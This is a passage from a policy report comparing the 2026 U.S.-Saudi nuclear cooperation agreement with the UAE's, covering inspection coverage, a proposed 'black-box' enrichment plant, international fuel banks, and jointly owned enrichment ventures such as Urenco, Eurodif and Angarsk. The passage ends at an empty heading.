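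| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, signed 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Renounced | Possible after a two-year joint study and written American agreement, to 5%, or to 20% after a further study |
| Reprocessing | Renounced | Not renounced; American consent needed for material under the agreement |
| Additional Protocol | Accepted | Not required |
| Extra inspections | Across the country | Only at sites of American-Saudi cooperation |
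| Suppliers | Free choice; a Korean group built the reactors | Preference for American "qualified suppliers" |
| Confidential terms | None known | Two side letters |

### Inspections at covered sites

The two governments wrote a bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the Additional Protocol. The IAEA would carry it out, but its board must approve it first. Inspectors could get access to "covered sites", where American-Saudi cooperation takes place, on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there. The Additional Protocol sets the same notice periods. Saudi Arabia would have to describe each building, report its imports of American nuclear material and technology, and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle.

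Elsewhere in the country, ordinary safeguards would apply. Suppose the IAEA heard that a workshop outside Riyadh was making centrifuge parts without American help. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors could ask to visit it the next day. Under the Saudi agreement, they could visit only covered sites, and if those visits did not answer their question, the two governments would "consult" with them about what to do next. The IAEA could still demand a special inspection, but it has hardly ever done so, and North Korea refused one in 1993. The agreement would also not cover uranium mines that Saudi Arabia ran alone, so inspectors might not know how much ore the country had.

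This gap matters because states have usually hidden weapons work away from their declared plants. Governments wrote the Additional Protocol in the 1990s after discovering secret programmes in Iraq and North Korea. An opposition group, not inspectors, exposed Iran's plant at Natanz.

Coverage would be much better if Saudi Arabia did all its nuclear work with American partners, since nearly every site would then be covered. Menton therefore thinks Congress should find out how long any promise of exclusivity lasts. The answer is probably in the side letters.

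### The black-box plant

American officials have discussed building the Saudi enrichment plant as a "black box," meaning that the host country could not see or operate the sensitive technology itself. The published text of the agreement does not describe such a plant, so the available details come from press reports.

American staff would install assembled centrifuges in a closed hall, run them and send broken ones back to the United States for repair. Saudi staff could manage the electricity, the guards and the movement of uranium gas cylinders in and out. IAEA inspectors would weigh the gas and measure its enrichment, which they can do without examining the machines. Saudi Arabia would have enrichment on its territory without learning how to build a centrifuge. Companies in France and the United States already run centrifuges on similar terms, but the United States has never supplied such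 a plant to a state without nuclear weapons.

The Arms Control Association doubts that a "black box" enrichment plant would keep the technology secret from Saudi Arabia. Saudi officials could learn about it during the joint study, and the kingdom's nuclear regulator might need design details to license the plant. Saudi Arabia would also have to declare the plant to the IAEA, and would need information about the plant to do so.

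Seizure is a greater danger than leaks, and keeping the centrifuge design secret does little to prevent it. A plant that fuelled one large reactor would do about 290 units of enrichment work a day. Enriching 4 per cent reactor fuel into a weapon's worth of uranium takes about 1,600 units, or less than six days of the plant's work. Starting from 20 per cent would take less than two days. A Saudi crew would need longer, because the manufacturer connects the centrifuges in a reactor-fuel plant to stop at low enrichment. The crew would have to rearrange the pipes or pass the uranium through several times, without help from the people who built the machines. Still, it might need weeks or months, and it would not have to build a centrifuge.

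The plant could also be attacked in a war. Yemen's Houthi movement has attacked Saudi infrastructure in 2026, and the United States and Israel have shown in Iran that governments will bomb enrichment plants they distrust. The United States has not explained how it would protect the machines in a conflict, or what would happen to them if American staff had to leave.

It is also unclear whose centrifuges the plant would use. The United States has little enrichment capacity of its own, and demand for that capacity will increase because American law will bar Russian reactor fuel after 2028. The agreement mentions technologies that need further development or demonstration in the United States first. A Saudi plant is therefore probably many years away, even if the study favours one.

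Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study did not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another country after ten years. If the report is right, Saudi Arabia has accepted only a delay on enrichment, unlike the UAE, which accepted a ban.

### The administration's case and its critics

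The administration presents the agreement as good for both business and strategy. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes a "decades-long, multi-billion-dollar partnership". Officials told Congress that earlier "inaction and indecision" had helped America's competitors, according to PBS News. Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies have been invited to bid for the first two Saudi reactors. If Washington had kept insisting on the gold standard, Saudi Arabia could have bought reactors from Russia or China with ordinary safeguards and no American say over enrichment.

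Officials also argue that critics exaggerate the risk of enrichment. Wright said there was no reason to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia soon, since the country did not yet have a reactor. Trump wrote that there would be "no enrichment of material". The agreement does not support Trump's claim, because it sets out the steps by which enrichment could begin. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the deal has "added layers of very stringent verification", which is fair for the sites it covers.

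The Arms Control Association replies that the agreement will make a Saudi bomb more likely and weaken rules that other suppliers still respect. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 states that coordinate their nuclear exports, agreed in 2011 to sell enrichment technology only to countries with the Additional Protocol or a comparable regional arrangement. The guideline is not binding, but the United States pushed for it. Neither Russia nor China has supplied such technology to Saudi Arabia. Russia also has a commercial reason not to, since it prefers to sell its reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel.

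The critics' best answer to the argument about competitors is that Washington could have competed for the reactors without agreeing to study enrichment. Rivals might well have won the reactor contracts, but there is no sign that any of them was about to offer enrichment. Saudi Arabia's record in the talks suggests it might have refused a deal without that study.

The commercial benefits are uncertain too. The Bush administration promised reactor sales when it made its nuclear agreement with India, but no American company has sold India a reactor since the deal was completed in 2008. A Saudi enrichment plant would also compete with American companies to fuel the reactors they hope to sell.

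Opposition in Congress is bipartisan. Marco Rubio, who recommended the deal to Trump as secretary of state, had earlier written a Senate bill with the Democrat Edward Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to renounce enrichment and accept the Additional Protocol. The bill did not pass.

### Congress and the demand about Israel

The U.S.-Saudi agreement had not entered into force by 3 December 2026. The Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington think tank, expected it to do so later that month (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). A 123 agreement of this kind can take effect without a vote of approval once it has been before Congress for 90 days. Long recesses do not count toward the 90 days, so a review that began in August was still running in December.

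Congress can stop the agreement only by passing a joint resolution, which Trump could veto. Markey and Jeff Merkley, another Democratic senator, introduced one on 15 October and said on 1 December that they expected a vote within days. The resolution was unlikely to pass, because Republicans would control both houses until January. The sponsors wanted senators on record and planned to seek restrictions once Democrats took control. Congress has imposed restrictions before, when it made export licences for China depend on certification that China was meeting non-proliferation conditions.

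The day after announcing the deal, Trump wrote that it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 framework under which the UAE and Bahrain recognised Israel. Saudi Arabia has long said it would not join without a roadmap to a Palestinian state, according to CNA's *Trump says US-Saudi nuclear deal conditional on country joining Abraham Accords* (2026). Under President Biden, Saudi Arabia had instead demanded nuclear cooperation in exchange for recognising Israel, as Brookings explains.

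In July the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) predicted that the Saudis would call Trump's bluff by waiting. Trump sent the agreement to Congress a month later, and its text did not include the condition. An official told The National (2026) that the agreement would still "only move forward" if Saudi Arabia joined, and the White House was repeating this in December. Saudi officials have avoided arguing about the condition.

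The demand is therefore not binding under the agreement, but Trump could still act on it. He could withhold the diplomatic notes that the two governments normally exchange to bring such an agreement into effect, or the export licences that American companies need afterwards. Either step would also delay the reactor sales that are his main argument for the deal.

### When a state renounces enrichment

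The UAE agreed not to enrich uranium, but it had no enrichment plant and little need for one. Four reactors are too few to make an enrichment plant economical, and several competing companies would sell the UAE fuel. It also needed to repair its reputation, because the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network had moved centrifuge parts through Dubai. Renouncing enrichment was an easy way for it to gain the trust of Congress.

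Saudi Arabia had less reason to agree. Its leaders want to be able to match Iran, and a promise not to enrich would have removed that option. It also had other bidders for its reactors and could wait for an American administration that wanted the sale more than the promise. Jordan, which hoped to use its own uranium, resisted as well. Taiwan accepted, but it relies on American protection against China and once had a secret weapons programme that the United States made it close. The states that accepted the gold standard mostly gave up little by doing so or could not risk refusing. States have been least willing to accept it where other governments had most reason to want it.

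The UAE's ability to choose among fuel suppliers mattered as much as its good intentions. A country that gave up control over its compute today would not have a similar choice of suppliers, because nearly all the best AI chips depend on American technology.

An exception for one state also changes what others can ask for. Even before anyone builds an enrichment plant, the UAE can argue that the Saudi agreement is more favourable than its own and ask Washington for talks. It might not want enrichment, but it could use the request to obtain something else, much as Saudi Arabia could cite the UAE's exemption from American chip licences. The clause that allows this was a sensible protection for the state that went first, because without one, a government that promises early ends up worse off than neighbours who held out.

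South Korea's 123 agreement allowed enrichment below 20 per cent if a joint commission approved, and in November 2025 Trump dropped the long-standing American opposition to using that option. The two governments are now negotiating the scope of enrichment, though the United States will not supply the enrichment technology. The Council on Foreign Relations expects later buyers to ask for relaxed terms too.

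Menton is more cautious about the precedent. The Saudi terms depend on a large role for American companies, and Washington may refuse similar safeguards to a country that buys reactors elsewhere. Much also depends on whether the study leads to a plant. These points make other states less likely to get the same deal, but will not stop them from asking for it.

The exception may do the most harm in the talks with Iran, which has always objected to restrictions that its neighbours escape. The Arms Control Association warns that Iran will be less willing to accept the Additional Protocol or a long halt to enrichment if Saudi Arabia can avoid the protocol and might enrich after a two-year study. A working Saudi plant would take much longer than two years, but Iranian negotiators can already cite the agreement. Trump has suggested that Iran stop enriching for 15 to 20 years. If that halt and the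 Saudi study both began at the end of 2026, the study would end 13 to 18 years before the halt.

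## Fuel banks as a substitute for national enrichment

The UAE could safely give up enrichment because six competing companies were ready to supply its reactors. In the early 1970s, the United States was the only country selling enrichment abroad on a large scale, and within a few years it turned away new customers and then withheld fuel from an existing one, India. Both episodes gave other governments a respectable reason to want enrichment plants of their own. A fuel bank is meant to remove that reason by holding a reserve of low-enriched uranium (LEU) for states that are refused supply.

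### The American order book closes

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran three enrichment plants, began to require customers to commit eight years before the first delivery to buying at least ten years of enrichment. Buyers who needed their first fuel between mid-1978 and mid-1982 had until 30 June 1974 to sign. The oil crisis had made nuclear power more attractive, and the commission received many orders. According to the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the plants could serve reactors with a combined capacity of at most 320,000 megawatts. With contracts for 273,000 megawatts and requests for another 91,000, the commission stopped signing contracts on 9 June.

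The cause was a shortage of capacity, but foreign policy influenced who got the remaining capacity. During the suspension the commission signed provisional contracts for one reactor in Egypt, one in Israel and two in Iran, because President Nixon had promised them. Its usual first-come, first-served rule would have given Western European buyers one firm contract for their 33 requests and Japanese buyers 25 for their 27, so the commission moved five of Japan's contracts to France, West Germany and Spain.

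All 15 waiting American requests eventually led to firm contracts, but only 33 of the 78 foreign ones did. The commission offered the other 45 foreign customers contracts that depended on American regulators approving plutonium as reactor fuel. Nixon promised to supply these customers regardless of what the regulators decided. Customers signed only 27 of these contracts and later gave up 25 of them, in some cases because they had taken over another buyer's firm contract.

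The order book stayed closed for about five years. Neff and Jacoby (1979) concluded in *Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, an MIT study, that the closure damaged confidence in the United States and pushed buyers towards the Soviet Union and new European enrichment companies. Around the time the book reopened, staff at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, reported that Europeans saw American policy as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive".

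### The fuel for Tarapur

In 1963 the United States signed an agreement to supply LEU for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years, the country's foreign minister told the lower house of parliament (Lok Sabha, *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply*, 1981). India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974. In 1978 the US Congress passed a law that made continued supply depend on India accepting safeguards on all its nuclear plants, including those it had built itself. India, which had never joined the NPT, refused.

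The American government had already held back a shipment of 7.6 tonnes, due in September 1977, while Congress debated the new law. President Carter told the Indian parliament in January 1978 that the fuel would come, according to a government statement to the Lok Sabha (1978). The NRC still did not approve it, and the station had to generate less electricity. An Indian newspaper editorial, *Breach of an agreement* (Girilal Jain Archive), complained that Washington had in effect cancelled the deal by changing its terms afterwards.

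India's foreign minister told the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1982), that the United States had proposed in July 1982 that France take over the supply. France did so, but as the original 30 years ran out, it indicated that it might continue only if India joined the NPT, according to the India Environment Portal's *France stops supply of uranium*.

The American position was reasonable after India's nuclear test, but the condition was new and covered plants unrelated to Tarapur. Other buyers could see that a long-term contract lasted only as long as the supplier's legislature allowed.

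### The expert report of 2005

The idea of an international reserve is older than these disputes. President Eisenhower proposed a bank of nuclear material in 1953, in the speech that led to the IAEA. Governments returned to the idea after 1974 and spent more than a decade studying it. An IAEA committee on supply assurances met from 1980 to 1987 but failed, like the earlier studies, mainly because governments could not agree on what a state must promise to qualify for supply.

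Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, revived the question in 2003 and appointed a group of experts the next year. Their report, the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), is often cited as INFCIRC/640. The experts thought the market already met most buyers' needs. In two years, for example, one Finnish nuclear power plant had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. Some governments might still want more assurance than the market offered, so the experts described three levels of guarantee. Enrichment companies could promise to replace one another's deliveries, a group of governments could back that promise, or the IAEA could act as guarantor.

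At each level, the experts expected the buyer to accept the Additional Protocol in return and to renounce building its own enrichment and reprocessing plants, at least while its supply contract lasted. They wanted these commitments to be voluntary. They argued that a binding rule against national plants would change the bargain of the NPT, and that states without nuclear weapons would probably accept one only if it also bound the nuclear powers.

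The experts also said that, for a reserve to be credible, buyers would demand several suppliers, near-market prices, and a neutral way to decide whether a state was keeping its non-proliferation commitments. The uranium should carry no "national flags", meaning that no government could veto where it went. The experts were sceptical of a reserve that existed only as promises, because the uranium would sit in the countries least trusted by worried buyers.

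### Proposals with and without conditions

A dozen proposals followed, and they differed most in their conditions. In 2004 President Bush had called on the main exporters to guarantee fuel to states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Six supplier governments, including the United States and Russia, made a similar proposal in 2006 for states that had chosen not to build enrichment or reprocessing plants. The British proposal of 2007 required the Additional Protocol but not renunciation.

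Other governments proposed changes that went beyond the terms of sale. Austria suggested that all trade in nuclear fuel should eventually go through an international bank. Germany proposed an enrichment plant on land that a host state would hand over to the IAEA. Japan made the more modest proposal that states report their spare capacity at each stage of fuel production, so that the IAEA could match it to a buyer in need.

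According to the International Peace Institute's *Nuclear Energy, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament* (2010), the IAEA's board had by then actively considered only two of the proposals, a Russian reserve and a bank owned by the IAEA. Both survived because they set very few conditions for buyers. Harvey's 2011 study *From Theory to Reality* explains that board members who distrusted the idea refused any condition beyond the safeguards agreement that the NPT requires. Britain dropped the Additional Protocol from its proposal before the board approved it in March 2011. In six years, the condition for buyers had weakened from renouncing enrichment to keeping an obligation they already had. Designers of a compute reserve would face the same choice between strict conditions and broad support.

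### The IAEA bank in Kazakhstan

In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-governmental organisation, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a fuel bank if others gave $100 million. The United States pledged $49.5 million, the European Union up to €25 million, the UAE and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Kazakhstan also contributed, and the total came to $150 million, which NucNet, a nuclear news agency, says should cover 20 years of operation.

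The board approved the bank on 3 December 2010, but the first uranium arrived only in October 2019. Negotiating the agreement with Kazakhstan alone took almost three and a half years, according to Rauf (2015), who blames inexperience on both sides and the IAEA's demands. The uranium is stored in steel cylinders at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen. The IAEA owns it and rents the building for one euro a year, while Kazakhstan handles security and pays for safeguards.

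The stock is 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants work with. It contains about 61 tonnes of uranium, roughly one full core for a large reactor. A reactor replaces only part of its core at a time, so the stock would provide three reloads and keep one reactor running for about three years. The UAE's four reactors would use it up in nine months. Rauf estimates that the world market supplies more than 380 reloads a year, so the bank's three cannot distort it.

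A state can draw on the bank only as a last resort. The IAEA sets these conditions:

- Exceptional circumstances have interrupted the supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant.
- The state cannot get LEU on the market, from another government or by any other means.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its peaceful nuclear material.
- The IAEA's latest annual safeguards report found that it had not diverted any declared material.
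- The IAEA's board is not considering any safeguards problem in that state.

The director general decides whether a request qualifies and keeps the board informed. This protects a buyer from a hostile vote. But the last condition gives the board indirect influence, since an open safeguards case disqualifies a state. Harvey considers this a reasonable protection because a majority of the 35 members could reject a spurious accusation.

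The buyer pays the full cost of restocking the bank before the uranium leaves, so the bank offers security of supply but no discount. The buyer may use the uranium only for power-reactor fuel, and needs the IAEA's agreement to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on. Buyers don't have to give up enrichment, members keep their right to build their own fuel-cycle plants, and a state that already enriches uranium can apply.

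Before the bank started, some supplier governments wanted to keep a right of consent over the uranium they sold to it. This would have weakened the arrangement by letting them block deliveries to states they disliked. The IAEA's staff insisted on buying uranium without such conditions. Rauf agrees that this was necessary, because a bank that needed suppliers' permission could not protect states from those suppliers.

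The bank still has two weaknesses. Kazakhstan has no seaport, and the usual rail route to one runs several thousand kilometres through Russia to St Petersburg. Russia promised in 2015 not to interfere with the bank's cargoes, and the IAEA has looked at a route through China, but a great power controls the track on both routes. The bank also holds no finished fuel. A manufacturer has to turn the uranium into fuel rods designed for a particular reactor, so the bank is of little use if that manufacturer's government caused the supply disruption. Japan's proposal would have covered this step.

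### The Russian, American and British alternatives

Three governments offer supply assurances of their own.

| | Russian reserve at Angarsk | American Assured Fuel Supply | British Nuclear Fuel Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | December 2010 | August 2011 | March 2011 |
| Stock | 120 tonnes, worth about $250 million in 2010 | About 230 tonnes at the start, diluted from surplus highly enriched uranium | None; a promise not to block an existing contract |
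| Who decides | The IAEA's director general | The American government | The supplier's government, after the IAEA confirms that the buyer qualifies |
| Who may use it | IAEA members with safeguards on all peaceful nuclear work | Buyers that meet American export law, including a 123 agreement | NPT members with comprehensive safeguards |
| Price | Market price | Market price | Price in the contract |

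According to the IAEA, Russia pays for its reserve, including storage and safeguards. It also agreed in advance to release the uranium whenever the director general asks, which is a real concession from a supplier. But the uranium is in Siberia, so a buyer that fears Russia has to trust Russia to keep its promise. The American reserve gives a worried buyer the least protection from political pressure, since the government that might cut off its supply also decides whether to release the reserve.

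The British scheme is the cheapest and looks the weakest. Any supplier state can use it, and the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011) contains the model agreement. The supplier promises not to revoke an export licence while the buyer meets the conditions, unless its "published export licensing standards", which include its own legislation, require otherwise. A supplier could therefore change its law, as Congress did in 1978, and cut off another reactor like Tarapur without breaking the agreement. The agreement also lasts at most three years, while a reactor runs for decades. Harvey sees some value in the scheme because a supplier that refused an approved buyer could be accused of acting for political reasons. That may embarrass the supplier, but the buyer would still need to find fuel elsewhere.

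### Objections from developing countries

Eight of the IAEA board's 35 members voted against the Russian reserve in November 2009 and three abstained, according to a diplomat cited in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*. The board normally decides by consensus, so this was strong opposition to an offer of extra fuel.

The objectors feared that the offer would become a restriction. If the IAEA guaranteed fuel to everybody, the existing suppliers could say that nobody else needed an enrichment plant. A few rich countries and nuclear powers would keep the technology, and the rest would remain customers permanently. The Non-Aligned Movement told the 2010 NPT conference that it rejected attempts to discourage peaceful activities on the grounds of their "alleged 'sensitivity'".

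Supporters replied that the bank took away no rights. Glyn Davies, the American ambassador to the IAEA, said it would "protect the rights of all states", as the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA agrees on establishment of int'l nuclear fuel bank* (2010) reported. This fully answers the legal objection, because the bank's terms leave Article IV of the NPT unchanged. The political worry remains, because earlier proposals had asked states to renounce enrichment, and a later government could cite the bank as proof that a state had no need to enrich. The objectors were therefore sensible to insist on the wording they got.

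Some in the nuclear industry doubted that anyone needed the bank. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* reports that John Ritch, who led the World Nuclear Association, said nobody had explained how a law-abiding country that governments had denied fuel could then get it from the same governments through the IAEA. Part of the answer is that the IAEA has already bought the uranium, so suppliers do not have to agree again when a customer applies. Ritch also doubted that the situation would arise often, which is a stronger objection. The British paper accepted that the market worked well but argued that governments planning reactors still wanted extra confidence.

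### What the reserves have changed

No state is publicly known to have drawn on the IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan, the Russian or American reserve, or the British guarantee. They can still be worth having, as insurance can be without a claim. The Arms Control Association reported that IAEA staff described the agency's bank in 2010 as "designed to be used rarely".

There is also no known case of a state giving up enrichment because of a reserve. The UAE is the most likely candidate, but it renounced enrichment in its 2008 policy and 2009 agreement, before any of the reserves had opened. Its $10 million pledge to the IAEA bank suggests that it liked the idea, but it relied on contracts to protect the fuel supply for its own reactors. Saudi Arabia announced its plan for an entire nuclear fuel cycle in 2023, when the bank was fully stocked, and South Korea is now negotiating with Washington over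 enrichment. A reserve might have discouraged some government from ever considering a plant, but there would be no evidence of this.

The buyers in the two cut-offs that did most to damage trust in suppliers would not have qualified for help either. The customers Washington turned away in 1974 wanted ten years of enrichment for reactors that were not yet running. The 45 requests left without a firm contract covered roughly 44,000 megawatts of capacity, while the IAEA's bank holds one core for a reactor of about 1,000 megawatts. India needed so little that the bank could cover about eight shipments the size of the one the NRC held up in 1978. But India has no comprehensive safeguards agreement, so it would fail the bank's test, as it failed the American one.

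The reserves therefore suit a narrow group of states. A country with one or two reactors and a clean safeguards record, whose supplier cuts it off in a political quarrel, would gain up to three years to find another. It would probably have some time even without a reserve. Neff and Jacoby found in 1979 that most major nuclear countries could lose their enrichment supply for several years with little effect on their power output, because utilities kept large stocks and fuel took a long time to make. Countries with small programmes had less time, so a reserve is more useful to them.

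Fear of a cut-off is only one reason to want enrichment. The experts of 2005 listed four motives for a national plant besides making weapons material: independence from foreign suppliers, bad experience with them, prestige and industrial benefits, and the hope of producing more cheaply than others. They thought a supply guarantee would address the first two. Iran claims both, and the second is hard to dismiss because Iran invested in Eurodif and never received any enriched uranium from it. Yet the bank's rules exclude Iran because its safeguards case is before the board. States with disputed records are the most likely to lose their suppliers, and no responsible fuel bank could promise to serve them.

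A fuel bank offers nothing to a state that wants the technology itself. Saudi Arabia hopes to export fuel and to match Iran, and access to reserve uranium in Kazakhstan would help with neither aim. Harvey concluded that a state seeking enrichment for prestige or a weapons option would remain "unconstrained", and nothing since 2011 has proved him wrong. The bank does make it harder for a government with a good record to claim that it must enrich because nobody will guarantee its fuel, since it now has to explain why it has not asked to use the bank. If it replies that it wants the skills, the jobs or a say in the industry, the only international offer that comes close is a share in another country's plant.

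## Jointly owned enrichment plants

A share in another country's enrichment plant provides enriched uranium every year and usually some of the profits, whereas a fuel bank provides uranium only in an emergency. Governments tried joint ownership with Urenco in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany, with Eurodif in France and with a centre at Angarsk in Siberia. In 2025 American and Iranian negotiators considered a regional consortium that might have settled their dispute over Iranian enrichment.

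| | Who holds the technology | Who holds the veto | What a partner can do if cut off | Effect on national plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco | The three partners together | Each of the three governments | Go to arbitration, and rely on the plant on its own soil | Merged three national programmes into one |
| Eurodif | France | France | Sue for its money | None in Belgium, Italy or Spain; strengthened Iran's case for its own |
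| Angarsk | Russia | Russia | Buy elsewhere | No visible effect |
| Proposed consortium with Iran | Never agreed | Never agreed | Depends on who hosts the plant | Iran still wanted enrichment at home |

### Urenco and its three vetoes

In the late 1960s Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were each developing centrifuges. In March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo, agreeing to pool the work. Each country has a third of the resulting company, Urenco, and a plant on its own territory, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute.

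The treaty, published by the UK government as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), puts a Joint Committee of the three governments above the companies. Each government has one vote and every decision must be unanimous. The committee decides whether to export equipment or enriched uranium, license the technology abroad, build a major plant at a given site or change who owns the companies. One government can therefore block a sale that the other two want.

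West Germany's 1975 agreement with Brazil suggests that this veto mattered. West Germany promised Brazil a complete nuclear fuel cycle, but for enrichment it transferred the jet nozzle, an experimental German process that the treaty did not cover. Sending centrifuges would have required British and Dutch consent. Brazil never got the jet nozzle fully working. The veto kept Urenco's technology out of Brazil, but Brazil still learned to enrich uranium by secretly developing its own centrifuges in the 1980s.

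The partners also gave up the right to use centrifuges commercially on their own. A government that wants to start a commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint companies, and can go ahead alone only if they have not accepted within four months. In return, the companies must try to fill every enrichment order from customers in the three countries, even if that means building more capacity. They are bound to fill a country's orders if it covers any extra cost the other partners will not pay. Disputes can go to an arbitration panel whose ruling is final, unless a partner objects on security grounds.

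These rights are much stronger than any a fuel bank offers, and each partner has a working plant within reach of its own police and courts. Frank von Hippel, an American physicist quoted by Responsible Statecraft, describes a further safeguard. One country makes the centrifuges, another designs the next generation, and the third hosts the headquarters, so a partner that seized its local plant would struggle to replace the machines.

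Urenco is the best evidence that joint ownership can replace separate national programmes. But its founders were allies that already had the technology, and none had to settle for a plant abroad. Inspectors from Euratom, the EU's nuclear authority, can also enter the Dutch and German plants immediately, and the European Commission can impose penalties. Few groups of states could copy these conditions. Later treaties extended the original treaty's rules to Urenco's American plant and its French partnership.

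### How Khan took the centrifuge designs

The veto applies only to transfers proposed to the committee, so it did not stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, from taking centrifuge designs. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Within a week he had visited the enrichment plant at Almelo without clearance, and his employers let him return many times. In late 1974 the Dutch partner asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, and he had 16 days with them unsupervised. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, notes that Khan had already written to Pakistan's prime minister in September 1974 to offer his services.

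Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers of centrifuge parts and materials. The contacts were probably as useful as the blueprints, because Pakistan could order parts from the same companies that served Urenco. Pakistan enriched its first uranium in April 1978, using machines adapted from one of the German designs. Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya. The 2015 nuclear agreement let Iran keep running an old type of centrifuge derived from the same German design.

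Dutch intelligence began to watch Khan soon after he started at FDO, but American officials, who wanted to learn more, twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him. When Margaret Thatcher was asked in the British parliament why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain, she replied that she had made her concern "very clear" to the Dutch prime minister (Hansard, 1980). By then the Joint Committee had agreed to monitor security more closely and to require regular reports from the security authorities of all three countries (Hansard, 1979). A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was overturned two years later because he had not received a proper summons.

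Sharing the technology made the theft easier. Khan could read German designs in the Netherlands because the partners had pooled their work, and a subcontractor in one country was careless with another country's secrets. Such a partnership is only as secure as its least careful member, and requiring unanimous votes on exports does not fix this weakness.

### Eurodif and Iran's missing uranium

Eurodif, founded in 1973, avoided this risk by keeping the technology in one country. France ran the plant under French law, while the other partners provided money and bought enriched uranium. Iran joined by taking over Sweden's 10 per cent share (Nephew and Clawson, 2025, *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*). But without access to the technology, the partners could not easily judge decisions about the plant, such as whether to invest in newer methods.

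In 1974 the Shah of Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the Eurodif plant, and the loan entitled Iran to buy a tenth of the plant's output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* put Eurodif's output in 2006 at 8 million units of enrichment work a year. A tenth of that would have supplied seven large reactors and was about 180 times the capacity of Iran's own centrifuges under the 2015 agreement.

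Iran was the first to break its Eurodif contract, although it now cites Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers cannot be trusted. Ayatollah Khomeini had little interest in nuclear power, and after the 1979 revolution his government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. It then asked for the loan back with interest. France replied that Iran owed more money for the enrichment the Shah had ordered. French companies went to court to claim the loan repayments as compensation, in *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (2021).

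The two governments settled at the end of 1991, and Iran received $1.6 billion for the loan and interest. If France paid it all at the end, the interest came to less than 3 per cent a year over 17 years, well below American inflation. By then Iran had changed its mind and wanted the enriched uranium. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990.

Iran remained a part-owner throughout. Its atomic energy organisation held 40 per cent of Sofidif, a French-Iranian company that owned a quarter of Eurodif, so Iran indirectly owned 10 per cent of Eurodif. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement by French Ministry of Foreign Affairs Spokesperson on Iran's Position* (2007) explained that under the 1991 settlement this stake carried no access to technology and no right to enriched uranium. The stake paid dividends, but France blocked them in 2007 to comply with UN sanctions.

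France had a reasonable legal case, since a customer that cancels an order cannot expect to revive it 12 years later on the old terms. Iran's complaint still has force, because it owned a tenth of the company and had no way to get uranium from it. The plant was in France, French law governed it, and Iran's only remedy was a claim for money. Belgium, Italy and Spain accepted the same terms and do not run enrichment plants of their own. As France's allies and neighbours, they could expect deliveries to continue. Iran's membership instead gave it a lasting argument for enriching at home.

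### The Angarsk centre

In early 2006 Russia offered Iran a joint venture that would enrich uranium on Russian soil if Iran gave up enrichment at home. Iran gave mixed signals, and Arms Control Today suggested that Iran's experience with Eurodif might explain why. Russia was also proposing international fuel centres open to any country, and in May 2007 it founded the first one at Angarsk with Kazakhstan.

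The centre began as a trading company with no enrichment capacity of its own. It was to place orders at the Russian plant next door, according to PIR Center's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre in Angarsk and International Assurances of Supply* (2022). World Nuclear News' *International enrichment centre agreement signed* puts that plant's capacity at 2.5 million separative work units a year, about a tenth of Russia's total. The shareholders are companies authorised by their governments, and Russia does not share its centrifuge technology with them.

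According to an American diplomatic cable from November 2007, published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, shareholders would have priority for supplies and receive a share of any profits, though customers did not need to own shares. The Russian fuel exporter Tenex planned to reduce its holding from 90 per cent to 51 per cent while keeping control. Ukraine bought 10 per cent in 2010, according to the WISE Uranium Project, and Armenia also joined.

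Governments that join the International Uranium Enrichment Centre take on few obligations. The IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre* states that the project aims to provide access to enrichment without restricting members' own nuclear fuel programmes. UNIDIR describes the centre as restricting them, but the IAEA's account fits the members' few obligations better. None of Russia's three partners runs an enrichment plant, but this is weak evidence of the centre's influence, since Armenia has one working power reactor and Kazakhstan had none when it joined.

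In a 2007 statement to the IAEA, quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Russia said that a country that kept its non-proliferation commitments must be sure of receiving its services "whatever the turn of events". Ukraine has since been at war with Russia and cannot realistically collect uranium from Siberia, and it does not have enough shares to outvote the Russian majority. It has turned to Western fuel suppliers instead, which it could have done without owning shares. Fuel from the separate Russian reserve at Angarsk, which the IAEA can release, would be no easier to ship out.

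### Black-box centrifuges

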